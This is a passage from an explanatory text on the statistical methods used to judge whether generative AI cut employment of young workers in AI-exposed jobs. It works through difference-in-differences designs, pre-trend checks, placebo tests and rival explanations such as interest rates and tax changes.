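A third difference subtracts the older workers' gap from the young workers' gap, which gives −0.179 − 0.001 = −0.180. Its standard error comes from a single regression that includes both age groups and a fixed effect for every occupation. The regression compares young accountants with older accountants, for example, which removes any shock that changes employment of both by the same percentage. Only occupations that employ both age groups contribute to the estimate.

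The third difference assumes that, without AI, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs would have changed equally at both ages. A general hiring freeze would violate this assumption because it affects entrants first. The third difference also assumes that AI did not change the older group's gap. If AI raises demand for experienced staff, subtracting their gain exaggerates the loss among the young. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of older group. For quintile 4, it is −0.148 with workers aged 35 to 40 and −0.210 with workers aged 41 to 49. The placebo is more useful than the subtraction because readers can see each group's result and judge whether AI could have affected it.

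### Comparing jobs inside one firm

To compare more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate, separately for each age group,

log E[y_fqt] = Σ_q Σ_j γ_qj × 1[t = j] × 1[quintile = q] + α_fq + λ_ft

Here y_fqt is the number of workers in quintile q at firm f in month t, and E is its expected value. The sums leave out quintile 1 and November 2022. The firm-by-quintile effect α_fq absorbs the firm's usual mix of jobs, and the firm-by-month effect λ_ft absorbs anything that changes employment in all its jobs by the same proportion. γ_qj is the change in quintile q since November 2022, relative to quintile 1.

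Suppose a firm had 20 young workers in quintile 5 jobs and 10 in quintile 1 jobs in November 2022, and has 12 and 9 in June 2026. The ratio between the groups fell from 2 to 1.33, so γ = log(1.33/2) = −0.41, a relative decline of a third that does not depend on how much the firm shrank overall.

Only firms with young workers in at least two quintiles identify γ. A software consultancy whose young staff are all in quintile 5 contributes nothing to the estimate, because its firm-by-month effect fits its headcount exactly. If it stops hiring graduates, the lost jobs affect the long difference but not the within-firm estimate.

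The regression uses a Poisson model instead of ordinary logarithms because many of these counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm. Dropping the zeros would discard the firms that matter most, those that stopped employing juniors in exposed jobs. Adding 1 to every count keeps these firms but distorts the size of changes. Going from 1 worker to 0 becomes log(1/2) = −0.69, almost the same as going from 100 to 50, which becomes log(51/101) = −0.68. A Poisson regression models the logarithm of the expected count instead of the expected logarithm of the count, so the zeros can stay in the data. The counts need not follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the equation for their average is right. Larger firms also have more weight in the estimate. If one firm goes from 100 workers to 90 and another from 1 to 0, the estimate is the fall in their total from 101 to 90, or about 11%.

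By June 2026, with the loosest sample rules, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to quintile 1 by 6.8 log points in quintile 5 (p = 0.03) and by 11.3 log points in quintile 4 (p = 0.003). A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, so small changes in log points are close to percentage changes. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero.

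In the raw data for June 2026, quintile 5 stood at about 88 and quintile 1 at about 108.5, with November 2022 as 100. Only about a third of this gap of 21 log points remains within firms. Most of the rest reflects differences between firms, along with firms that the regression cannot use. The regression is right to leave those firms out if they shrank because of interest rates or a slump in their industry, but if they shrank because AI does what they sell, it removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Within firms, quintile 4 fell further than quintile 5, so the most exposed jobs did not lose the most.

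### Sensitivity to data processing

The within-firm estimate for quintile 5 fell sharply when Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their data in August 2026. Their first version used only firms with at least 10 young workers in every month and at least 100 worker-months in each quintile, an average of about two workers a month. A worker-month is one person employed for one month. The table shows the estimates for ages 22 to 25 in log points.

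| Data | Minimum per firm | Quintile 4 | Quintile 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through July 2025, original processing | 10 a month, 100 worker-months per quintile | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| Through June 2026, new processing | 10 a month, 100 worker-months per quintile | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| Through June 2026, new processing | 10 a month, 50 worker-months per quintile | −12 (significant) | −6 (not significant) |
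| Through June 2026, new processing | One worker in each firm-month and firm-quintile | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

The second row uses eleven more months of data than the first, with better matching of job codes and missing codes filled in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the processing but do not report how much each change contributed. The extra months are an unlikely cause, because the raw gap widened over that time. The processing could easily matter in a regression like this one. If a firm has two young workers in quintile 5, moving one of their job titles to quintile 4 halves the firm's quintile 5 count and raises its quintile 4 count. Many such moves cancel in the totals for the whole sample.

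The change is smaller than the move from p = 0.02 to p = 0.26 suggests. A p-value of 0.26 on an estimate of −5.3 implies a standard error of about 4.7, so the 95% interval runs from about −14.5 to +4 and still includes the original −11.7. With the new data, this regression cannot determine how large the decline in quintile 5 is, but the new data do not show that the decline was an error. The quintile 4 estimate changes much less. Researchers whose result depends this much on data processing and sample rules should report every row of such a table.

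### Clustering where exposure varies

A standard error should reflect how many independent comparisons the data contain. Exposure varies between occupations, so there are about as many independent comparisons as occupations, however many workers or months the data cover. A panel of 600 occupations over 66 months has 39,600 rows but only 600 exposure scores. An occupation that shrinks unexpectedly in 2023 is usually still small in 2024, and a formula that treats the rows as independent counts the same decline as new evidence each month. Clustering by occupation allows the errors in all of an occupation's rows to be correlated.

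Data on individuals have the same problem. If an occupation has m workers in the data and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 1,000 workers and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 3.3.

Similar occupations can also share shocks, as programmers and software developers do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also clustered the standard errors in their long-difference regression by about 90 broader occupation groups. The standard errors were similar, and slightly smaller once they added controls. Clustering this way accounts for shocks shared within a group of occupations, but not for a shock to all office work, which violates parallel trends and can't be corrected by adjusting the standard errors.

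Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, or when a few large occupations carry most of the weight. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) regressed the share of work hours spent using AI on exposure across 22 broad occupation groups and found a slope of 0.23. A standard small-sample correction gave an interval of −0.09 to 0.56. A wild bootstrap, which re-estimates the slope many times after randomly changing the signs of the regression's residuals, gave 0.04 to 0.42. Only the first interval includes zero, so with so few groups the choice of method can decide whether a result counts as significant.

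The within-firm regression clusters by firm instead. This accounts for chance in which firms are in the sample and allows each firm's errors to be correlated from month to month. But a quintile contains the same occupations at every firm. If a change in tax rules reduced demand for junior accountants everywhere, the decline would appear at thousands of firms, and clustering by firm would treat each firm's decline as separate evidence. The p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 therefore probably understate the uncertainty about AI's effect.

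### The smallest effect a study could find

A statistically insignificant result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect of a plausible size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would find significant 80% of the time. At the 5% significance level, it is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

| Estimate for quintile 5 | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
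|---|---|---|
| Long difference, ages 22–25 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| Long difference, ages 35–40 | 3.1 points | 9 points |
| Within firms, loosest rule, ages 22–25 | about 3.1 log points | 9 log points |
| Within firms, original rule, ages 22–25 | about 4.7 log points | 13 log points |

With the original sample rule and the new data, the within-firm regression can reliably detect only effects larger than the 11.7 log points of the first version, so its null result for quintile 5 is weak evidence against a decline.

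Null results for workers of all ages have a similar weakness, because they can miss a large decline among young workers. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Yale Budget Lab's CPS comparison of more and less exposed occupations. They found that employment grew 1.3 log points more in the more exposed group, with an interval from −5.0 to +7.6, which implies a minimum detectable effect of about 9 log points. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample. If their employment in exposed jobs fell by 19% and nobody else's changed, employment in those jobs across all ages would fall by only about 1.4%, which the CPS comparison had almost no chance of detecting.

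To see what the CPS interval excludes, Meng and Chen compare it with a benchmark in which every hour that AI saves becomes an hour less of employment. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they work with AI, so the benchmark is a fall in employment of 0.36 log units for each unit of work time done with AI. The lower end of the CPS interval, a relative decline of 5.0 log points, corresponds to a fall of 0.39 on the same scale. The null result is therefore compatible with all the saved time becoming lost employment. The calculation depends on assumptions that Meng and Chen chose after seeing the main results, including that all occupations respond in the same way. They also found that one version of the test excluded the benchmark with 499 bootstrap draws but not with about two million. A researcher whose result lies this close to a threshold should increase the number of draws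 before reporting it.

Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of observations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) tests this by re-estimating its results on random samples of 50,000 from about 2.7 million observations. Samples 53 times smaller should have standard errors √53 ≈ 7.3 times larger, and the actual ratio was about 7.4. The rule holds only if each new observation adds independent information. Adding more accountants to a study of 600 occupations makes the count of accountants more precise, but the study still has only 600 occupations.

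### Converting estimates to a common unit

Some studies report percentages and others log points. A decline of x log points is a proportional decline of 1 − e^(−x/100), so the 6.8 log points for quintile 5 equal a 6.6% decline, and the 11.3 for quintile 4 equal a 10.7% decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem to have made a mistake in converting log points to percentages. Their November 2025 version reported a decline of 15 log points, which is 13.9%, but gave a headline of 16%. That figure matches e^0.15 − 1, which is the gap as a percentage of the exposed group's level rather than the comparison group's. The first version's headline of 13% is also higher than the 11% that its 11.7 log points imply. In the July 2025 data, switching from the regression to the raw gap of 15% therefore added about four percentage points to the headline, rather than the two that the published percentages suggest.

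Exposure also comes in different units. Dominski and colleagues report that employment of workers under 30 fell by 8% per standard deviation of their exposure measure, which is about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 apart. Since the outcome is in logarithms, the decline for d standard deviations is 1 − 0.92^d:

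| Difference in exposure | Standard deviations | Implied decline in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.83 | 7% |
| One standard deviation (12 points) | 1 | 8% |
| 10th to 90th percentile (31 points) | 2.56 | 19% |
| Quintile 1 to quintile 5 (34 points) | 2.8 | 21% |
| Whole scale (100 points) | 8.3 | 50% |

The 8% decline converts to a 21% gap between quintile 5 and quintile 1, close to the 19% gap in the payroll data. The match is rough because the studies differ in age group, dates and exposure measure. The conversion also assumes a straight line, which the payroll estimates do not follow. The last row is an extrapolation, because very few occupations, if any, are a full 100 points apart.

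The bell-curve shortcut fails for scores with many zeros. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero on Anthropic's observed exposure measure, so the 10th percentile among workers is also zero. The standard deviation can still be used to convert estimates to the full scale. Meng and Chen regressed employment growth between May 2022 and May 2025 on that measure across 686 occupations, using the government's yearly survey of employers, and found a coefficient of −0.0069 per standard deviation. One standard deviation is 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, so dividing the coefficient by 0.18 gives −0.038 for the whole scale, with an interval from about −0.12 to +0.04. Readers don't need these approximations when researchers publish the standard deviation, the percentiles and the average score of each quintile, all weighted in the same way as the regression.

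## Checking whether trends diverged before ChatGPT

If employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already growing at different rates before ChatGPT, the estimate would be biased however large the sample, and its standard error would not reflect that bias. Nobody can observe how the two groups would have grown after November 2022 without AI, so researchers compare their growth before then. A difference in growth before the event is called a pre-trend, and finding one makes the parallel trends assumption hard to defend.

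### Reading the estimates before the event

In an event study, the estimates for the months before the reference month show whether trends had already diverged. If the reference month is November 2022, a positive estimate for 2021 means that employment in exposed jobs, relative to less exposed jobs, was higher in 2021 than in November 2022. Exposed jobs were therefore already in relative decline before ChatGPT's release.

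Most researchers check the plot for any single estimate from before the event that differs significantly from zero. Some test all the earlier estimates jointly, which can detect small deviations that are not individually significant. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) examined 12 papers from three leading economics journals. All plotted a confidence interval for each earlier estimate, but only one reported a joint test, and none discussed how large a pre-trend its data could rule out.

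### Why passing the test is weak evidence

A study can pass this check because the trends were parallel or because its data are too noisy to reveal a difference. If the estimate for one year before the event has a standard error of 2 points, a true trend of 3.9 points a year (1.96 standard errors) has an even chance of going undetected. Over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, that trend would add up to 14 points, most of the 18-point gap between quintiles 5 and 1 in the payroll data.

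Roth ran simulations based on the 12 papers, adding trends that the usual test would miss half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

The bias can also be larger among studies that pass the test, because chance errors in the reference period affect the estimates on both sides of it. Suppose exposed jobs lose 2 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI. With 2022 as the reference year, the estimates should be +2 for 2021 and −2 for 2023. If the 2022 sample happens to put exposed jobs 2 points too high, both estimates fall by 2. The 2021 estimate becomes zero, so the study passes, and the 2023 estimate becomes −4, which doubles the bias. In most of the cases Roth simulated, bias was larger among samples that passed, and for the first period after the event it was up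 to about twice as large.

Requiring flat pre-trends for publication helps when only some studies in a field have sound comparisons, but Roth shows that it hardly helps when nearly all of them share the same bias. That is a danger here because most studies of generative AI compare the same office jobs with the same manual jobs around the same date.

### How large a violation would overturn the result

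Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range of possible effects. The estimate for any period after the event is the true effect plus the difference in trends that would have occurred anyway. Researchers assume that the differences in trends they saw before the event limit the size of this later difference, rather than assuming it is zero, and then calculate which effects remain possible.

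Here is an invented event study with 2022 as the reference year. The numbers are the exposed group's lead in points:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 |

One way to set the limit is by relative size. In ModernDiD's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to software for the method, the formula is

|δ_(t+1) − δ_t| ≤ M̄ × (largest change between consecutive periods before the event)

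where δ_t is the difference in trends at date t. Before the event the lead changed by 2 points a year. With M̄ = 1, the difference in trends can therefore move by at most 2 points a year afterwards, or 6 points by 2025. The observed −12 is then compatible with any effect from −18 to −6.

The other way is to limit how sharply the trend can bend, by letting its slope change by at most M from one period to the next. With M = 0, the old slope of −2 continues, so the trend accounts for −6 by 2025 and leaves an effect of −6. With M = 1, the slope could steepen to −3, −4 and −5, which adds up to −12 and leaves no effect.

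| Assumption | Possible effects in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Parallel trends | −12 |
| Relative size, M̄ = 0.5 | −15 to −9 |
| Relative size, M̄ = 1 | −18 to −6 |
| Relative size, M̄ = 2 | −24 to 0 |
| Slope unchanged, M = 0 | −6 |
| Slope changes by up to 0.5 a year | −9 to −3 |
| Slope changes by up to 1 a year | −12 to 0 |

The breakdown value is the point at which the range first includes zero. Here it is 2 for relative size and 1 for the slope. The table leaves out sampling error, which the full method includes, so a real breakdown value would be lower. Rambachan and Roth suggest the relative-size limit when disturbances before and after the event are probably similar in scale, and the slope limit when the concern is a slow trend. The relative-size limit is the more natural choice after a pandemic.

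Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the relative-size limit to the CPS. They compare workers aged 22 to 25 with workers aged 30 to 49, in the most exposed fifth of occupations and in all others. Between July 2025 and September 2026, young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs was 12.7 log points lower than in early to mid-2022 (standard error 5.6). The breakdown value was 0.07, so a violation growing at 7% of the fastest rate seen before ChatGPT would make the decline insignificant. With six-month instead of annual periods and a slightly different window, the breakdown value was zero. Even with no allowance for diverging trends, the 95% interval runs from about −24 to −2 log points, so the low breakdown values reflect the survey's small size as much as an unsteady pre-trend.

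### Unemployment claims began rising in early 2022

In the October 2026 revision of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues use monthly counts of people claiming unemployment benefits from January 2015 to October 2025. The counts cover each state and 22 broad occupation groups, based on each claimant's last job. Frank and colleagues calculate an occupation's unemployment risk as

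risk = 4 × claimants ÷ (4 × claimants + workers)

They multiply by four because the counts cover one week a month. That overstates the level, since many people claim in all four weeks, but it does so throughout the period.

Unemployment risk is normally much lower in AI-exposed occupations, and this gap grew during the pandemic. The gap narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters after 2022. In the most exposed quintiles, risk reached its low point in early 2022, rose for several months and then levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The same early rise appears when exposure is measured with the index by Felten and colleagues or with scores based on Claude conversations.

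| Occupation group | Exposure score | Risk, 2015–19 | Risk, 2022 | Risk, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.15 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Risk was unusually low in 2022, and part of the later rise began before ChatGPT's release, so comparing 2022 with the following years can overstate the effect of exposure. In that comparison, risk rose by 87% in computer and mathematical jobs and by only 5% in construction. Compared with 2015–19, risk was up by only 19% in computer and mathematical jobs, and down by 3% in office support and 25% in construction. Exposed jobs have therefore still lost ground relative to construction since before the pandemic, which a return to normal would not explain.

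Frank and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to find the months when average risk shifted. It placed breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 in all five exposure quintiles, and one in spring 2023 in the three most exposed, after which risk flattened or fell. The April 2022 break is weak evidence that trends diverged before ChatGPT, because it also occurs in the least exposed quintile and so marks a turn in the whole labour market. The procedure also required at least 12 months between breaks, so it could not have placed breaks in both April and November 2022. The three April breaks are exactly 12 months apart, so this rule may have determined the April 2022 date.

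The occupation groups are coarse. Office and administrative support includes postal carriers as well as data entry clerks, and each quintile contains only four or five groups. The averages weight every state equally, so Wyoming affects them as much as Texas. California, where many software firms are based, has no claimants on record for most groups in most months since 2020. Frank and colleagues find the same timing when they exclude California, but they acknowledge that risk in computer jobs rose after ChatGPT's release in California, Washington and Alaska, where timing cannot rule out a contribution from AI.

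The main limit of the claims data is that they measure job loss and miss most first-time job seekers, whereas the divergence in the payroll data came from hiring. A levelling-off in claims after 2022 is therefore compatible with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The claims data are good evidence that something other than ChatGPT was hurting exposed workers in 2022, but poor evidence about whether AI reduced hiring in 2025.

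### Graduates of 2021 and 2022

To include people without a previous job, Frank and colleagues turned to LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compare its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 took 20% of all new jobs in a month but 18% of the exposed ones, its job gap would be −10.

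The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same pattern. They took more than their share of exposed jobs in their first four months after graduating, and this advantage faded after about six months. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse than the earlier ones, both before and after ChatGPT's release. The change at the release was small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Frank and colleagues found no such shortfall in the least exposed tenth of jobs.

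The class of 2021 was already behind in its first few months, in mid-2021. That was more than a year before ChatGPT and also before interest rates began rising in March 2022, so neither can explain how the shortfall began. A weakness of the measure is that each class's share depends on the others. If 2020 graduates who missed out during the pandemic found exposed jobs a year late, the class of 2021's share would fall even if just as many of its members got such jobs. Recent classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, whether exposed or not, which suggests a general difficulty in getting good first jobs.

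The same data show how a dataset's end date can create a false break in a trend. In the full sample, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs had searched longer than their classmates, which reversed the earlier pattern. But the records stop in December 2024, so they include only the 2024 graduates who found work quickly. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs. Researchers comparing classes should follow each one for the same length of time.

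One result in the study does seem consistent with an effect of AI. Before December 2022, a first job one standard deviation more exposed to AI paid 0.089 standard deviations more, and afterwards only 0.027 more. However, the salaries are estimates from a machine-learning model. The comparison also has only two periods, so it cannot show whether the premium was already shrinking before then.

### The pandemic boom and the old baseline

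Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged before ChatGPT. Their reply concerns how far exposed jobs have fallen since. Among workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records back to 2018, they follow employment in quintile 5 relative to quintile 1. With the average for 2018–19 set to zero, the path is roughly:

| Date | Relative position of quintile 5 |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 average | 0 |
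| Mid-2020 | +13 |
| November 2022 | about +1 |
| June 2026 | −17 |

Exposed jobs gained 13 points during the pandemic and then lost 30, leaving them 17 points below their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped around November 2022, when the pandemic gain had been erased. Instead it continued for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were stable and then fell.

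This is a good argument against a temporary boom as the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence that something new began in November 2022. Quintile 5 lost about 12 points in the 29 months from mid-2020 to November 2022, and about 18 points in the 43 months from then until June 2026. Both are about 5 points a year on average. The actual path was less smooth, but the average decline was no faster after the release. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the decline should have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

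That level would be the wrong stopping point if exposed jobs were already losing ground before the pandemic. Suppose young workers' employment in quintile 5 had been falling behind by 2.3 points a year. Continuing from the middle of the 2018–19 baseline, that trend would produce the whole 17-point shortfall by June 2026. The trend alone would have put exposed jobs 9 points below the baseline in November 2022, but they were about 1 point above it, so 10 points of the pandemic boom would still have had to fade after that date. A slow decline that began before the pandemic and a slowly fading boom can therefore reproduce the entire path without AI.

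Two years of pre-pandemic data are weak evidence for ruling out such a trend. The trend would lower the line by only 2.3 points between 2018 and 2019, which a researcher could detect only with a standard error below about 1.2 points. The estimate could also be too small. If exposed jobs had been gaining 1 point a year before the pandemic, the true shortfall in June 2026 would be about 24 points, not 17.

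Using CPS data, Meng and Chen subtracted a straight-line trend fitted to 2018–2022, which changed their estimate from −12.7 to −13.3 log points. Leaving the pandemic months out of the trend gave −11.8. They find no sign that an earlier trend explains the gap, but the adjustments raise the standard errors to about 8, and the confidence intervals for both adjusted estimates include zero.

A rough version of the relative-size limit indicates how much divergence in trends the payroll result can withstand. The breakdown value is about 18 ÷ (3.6 × 13) = 0.4 if the largest yearly change before the release was the 13-point pandemic gain, and 18 ÷ (3.6 × 5) = 1 if only the later decline of 5 points a year counts. Allowing for sampling error would lower both. The result therefore holds only if the years after 2022 were calmer than the pandemic, which is plausible, since no shock of comparable size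 hit the labour market.

### Earlier downturns and placebo dates

The payroll records start too late to show how young workers in exposed jobs fared in earlier decades. The wage records behind the QWI go back further, and Meng and Chen used them to repeat the comparison for the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. They ranked industries by present-day exposure and compared employment changes in the top fifth with those in the rest. They then subtracted the gap for workers aged 35 to 44 from the gap for those aged 22 to 24. Each recession episode runs from a base year before the downturn to about three years later, and the recent episode runs from late 2021–2022 to the end of 2025. The table gives changes in employment in log points for the 21 states with data in all three episodes.

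| | 2001 | 2008–09 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The triple differences are nearly the same, although generative AI chatbots did not exist in 2001 or 2008. Young workers in office-based industries seem to fare worse than other workers whenever firms cut back on hiring, so a gap of this size and age pattern is not by itself evidence of an AI effect.

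The difference is that the recent gap opened without a recession. Employment of older workers fell in exposed industries in both earlier episodes, but it seems to have held up or grown slightly this time (+2.3, with a standard error of 1.7). To find out how unusual that is, Meng and Chen used placebo dates, a check that any researcher can add to a difference-in-differences study:

1. Choose dates on which nothing relevant happened.
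2. Run the same calculation as if the event had occurred on each of them, with the same length of baseline and follow-up.
3. Compare the real estimate with the range of false ones.

Meng and Chen's 30 placebo periods fall between 2004 and 2019, outside the 2007–09 recession. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from −8.4 to +8.3 log points, so the recent estimate of −17.8 is well outside the range for normal times. But the periods overlap, and 16 years contain only about five separate three-year periods, so the range is less certain than it would be with 30 independent estimates. They also designed this check after seeing their main results.

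A related check keeps the treatment date but randomly reassigns exposure among industries. Meng and Chen found that estimates as large as the real one were rare when they reassigned exposure across all industries (p = 0.002), but not unusual when they did so only within broad sectors (p = 0.121). The data therefore show clearly that young workers did badly in certain sectors, but less clearly that, within each sector, they did worse in the more exposed industries.

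A placebo test that uses a single date can mislead. In the payroll data, a placebo event in mid-2020, tracked up to November 2022, gives an "effect" of −12 points, while one in 2018–19 gives about +1. Researchers should test every feasible date and publish all the results, because otherwise they can pick the date that supports their conclusion.

### Whether November 2022 is the right date

The date on which exposed jobs started to fall behind depends on the data:

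| Data | Outcome | When the decline appears |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles | Graduates entering the most exposed jobs | Mid-2021 |
| Unemployment claims | Unemployment risk, all ages | Early 2022 |
| Wage records, studied by Tucker | Hiring of workers aged 22 to 24 | Late 2022 |
| ADP payroll, within firms | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 | 2024 |
| CPS | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25, relative to ages 30 to 49 | Mid-2025 |

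The CPS date is the least certain. Meng and Chen found a gap of −1.8 log points from November 2022 to June 2025, but they could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 log points or more. The other dates differ by up to three years, too much for all of them to mark the start of one effect. Part of the spread arises because job loss, hiring and headcount respond at different speeds. The rest probably reflects several causes acting one after another.

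Frank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's release is a poor event date because it changed public awareness and access, while AI's capabilities had been improving steadily. They cite estimates that the length of task a leading model can complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 and has doubled about every three months since 2024. They add that higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a change in American tax law affected the same occupations in 2022. The tax change made firms spread deductions for research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the tax point by showing that their result hardly changes when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

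In principle, AI could have affected employment before employers used it, if they cut hiring because of what they expected it to do. Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that makes this less likely. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

November 2022 works well as a baseline because pre-pandemic baselines give similar estimates. The payroll gap in June 2026 is about 18 points measured from November 2022 and about 17 measured from 2018–19. In the CPS, moving the baseline from 2022 to 2019 changes the estimate only from −12.7 to −11.9 log points. A mid-2020 baseline would give a payroll gap of 30 points, so the pandemic months are a poor choice.

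November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, is hard to defend as the date AI began to affect jobs. AI improves and spreads gradually, and its effects need not appear as a break in any particular month, so neither the lack of a break in November 2022 nor a decline that starts near then is evidence about whether AI affected jobs. Plotting the gap monthly from at least 2018, and repeating the estimate from a pre-pandemic baseline, lets readers see how much of the gap existed before ChatGPT and how much opened later.

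## Separating AI from interest rates, remote work and education

Office work went through several other shocks at about the time chatbots arrived. Interest rates rose, technology firms ended a hiring spree, many jobs stayed remote after the pandemic, and people looking for first jobs had spent part of their education in lockdown. Any of these could open an employment gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Researchers score how strongly each shock hit each occupation and add those scores to the regression as controls.

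Brynjolfsson and colleagues add controls to their long difference, mostly by sorting occupations into fifths on each control. The regression then compares occupations that differ in AI exposure but are in the same fifth of interest-rate sensitivity, for example. The table gives their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 in quintile 5, relative to quintile 1, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Control added | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
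|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | 0.036 | −0.250 to −0.108 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | 0.041 | −0.258 to −0.098 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −0.173 | 0.040 | −0.251 to −0.095 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −0.152 | 0.046 | −0.242 to −0.062 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 | 0.053 | −0.195 to +0.013 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and college share | −0.080 | 0.057 | −0.192 to +0.032 |

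Controlling for interest rates and remote work barely changes the estimate, but controlling for college share halves it. With all three controls (last row), the interval includes both zero and the uncontrolled estimate, so the data are consistent with no gap and with the original gap.

### Technology hiring and the research tax

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 change to Section 174 of the American tax code also made developers more expensive, because firms could no longer deduct their full salaries in the year they paid them. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on developers used to owe no federal corporate tax. Under the new rule it could deduct only 10% of the spending in the first year, so it owed 21% of $900,000, or $189,000.

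Leaving out technology jobs hardly changes Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result. At firms with records back to 2021, the quintile 5 estimate is −0.193 for all jobs, −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms. They drop the two groups separately, so the first exclusion keeps recruiters and support staff at software companies, and the second keeps programmers at banks. Even so, the estimates change too little for technology jobs to explain most of the decline. The payroll gap also widened in the year after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

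### The interest-rate dispute

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that these increases are the most plausible cause of the decline in employment among young workers. Both are economists at Google, which sells generative AI, so they have a stake in the answer.

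Researchers find that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They consider these sectors the most sensitive to the cost of capital. In 238 million American job ads, demand for the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Ads for exposed jobs had also fallen further than ads for other jobs in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. Ads for junior and senior staff in exposed jobs fell roughly in parallel, although junior ads should have fallen more if AI was replacing junior staff.

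A hiring freeze can reduce employment of the young without any bias against them. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because its oldest quarter ages out and nobody replaces them. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

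The same example also shows why a temporary hiring freeze can't fully explain the gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Once hiring resumes, the gap stops growing, and four years later the missing workers would all be over 25. A freeze that ended in 2023 would therefore have left a constant gap until about 2027. In the payroll data, the gap was still widening between July 2025 and June 2026, so employers were still hiring fewer entrants into exposed jobs, relative to other jobs, long after rates had peaked. The shortfall in hiring need not be large. In the imaginary occupation, hiring 20% fewer entrants for 43 months makes the youngest group about 18% smaller.

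The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) offers a version of the argument that allows for a lasting gap, in which firms in a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market keep creating few vacancies. But a general slowdown produces a gap between more and less exposed occupations only if it is deeper in the exposed ones, or if those occupations depend more on new entrants.

In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue that the jobs exposed to AI are not the ones most sensitive to interest rates. They use 2020 estimates by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner of how employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI, and the correlation between rate sensitivity and AI exposure across occupations is about −0.33. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 paper in support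 of the opposing view, because it found that rate rises hurt workers in easily automated jobs most. The two readings are compatible if the jobs that older machines could automate differ from the ones that chatbots can.

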